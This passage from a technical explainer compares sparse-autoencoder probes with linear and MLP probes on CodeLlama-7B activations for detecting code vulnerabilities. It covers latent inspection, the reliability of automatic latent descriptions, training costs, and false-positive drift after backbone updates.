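A team might still prefer an SAE probe because they can inspect the latents behind a score. If the most important latent is active on one project's licence header, the classifier is relying on a shortcut. If a latent for unchecked copying is active on many functions labelled safe, some of those labels may be wrong. An SAE probe can also separate the reasons for an alarm, which a dense probe combines into one score.

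Removing latents that seem irrelevant can improve a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight latents in a probe and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were small compared with the total drop in AUROC on shifted data.

Dense probes can reveal some of the same problems. After a latent exposed wrong labels in the set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression exposed them too. For code, a reviewer could examine the functions where a dense probe's prediction differs most from the label.

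Automatic descriptions of latents can be wrong. One latent in the same study detected Italian topics with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Even an accurate description doesn't prove that the SAE learned a concept. Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions by how well a language model could use them to predict when a latent would be active. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values.

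Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing a latent's description on hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the described ones but lack the property. For the description "missing length check", these would be functions that copy data in the same way but check its length first. If the latent is active on those too, it detects copying, and the description is wrong.

### Costs

For CodeLlama-7B and an SAE of SAGE's width, the classifiers differ enormously in size:

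| Classifier | Weights to train, approximately |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,100 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 8,200 |
| Probe on 128 latents of an existing SAE | 130 |
| Wide MLP | 268 million |
| Task-conditional SAE | 537 million |

Shan and colleagues report that SAGE took 2.6 hours to train on a 7B backbone, compared with 13.6 hours to fine-tune a backbone of the same size with LineVul's method and 69.6 hours for ReVD, which uses reinforcement learning. With a 34B backbone, SAGE has 2.15 billion trainable weights and took 15.8 hours. These comparisons show that training SAGE takes less time than training the backbone, but they don't include the linear probe, which takes seconds to fit.

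Much of SAGE's 2.6 hours may be spent on work other than training a single SAE. Ten passes through BigVul's 16,296 training functions, in batches of 256, take only about 640 updates. The rest of the time could go to running the backbone or training SAEs at several layers. A general-purpose SAE takes longer because it is trained on far more tokens. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, to train each SAE on 500 million tokens.

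SAGE trains a new SAE for each layer, so covering all 32 layers of CodeLlama-7B takes about 17 billion SAE weights, more than twice as many as the backbone has. A new backbone or dataset requires training them all again. Random copies and repeated seeds add more training, so a team may want to train SAEs at only three or four layers. The comparison is then fairer if the team also reports the best linear probe from those same layers, because a probe tuned over all 32 would have an advantage.

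Encoding one hidden state with a trained SAE takes about 268 million multiplications, roughly 4% of what the backbone uses to process one token. Last-token pooling uses only one hidden state per function, so the SAE adds almost nothing to the computation needed to scan a function.

A team that updates its backbone should remeasure the false positive rate of both linear and MLP probes, even if the AUROC looks the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes and their thresholds unchanged while the model was updated. False positive rates were off target by a factor of two or more in eight of nine settings for linear probes and seven of nine for MLPs, although the MLPs' AUROC moved by less than 0.01. Resetting the threshold brought the rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine settings for both kinds of probe.
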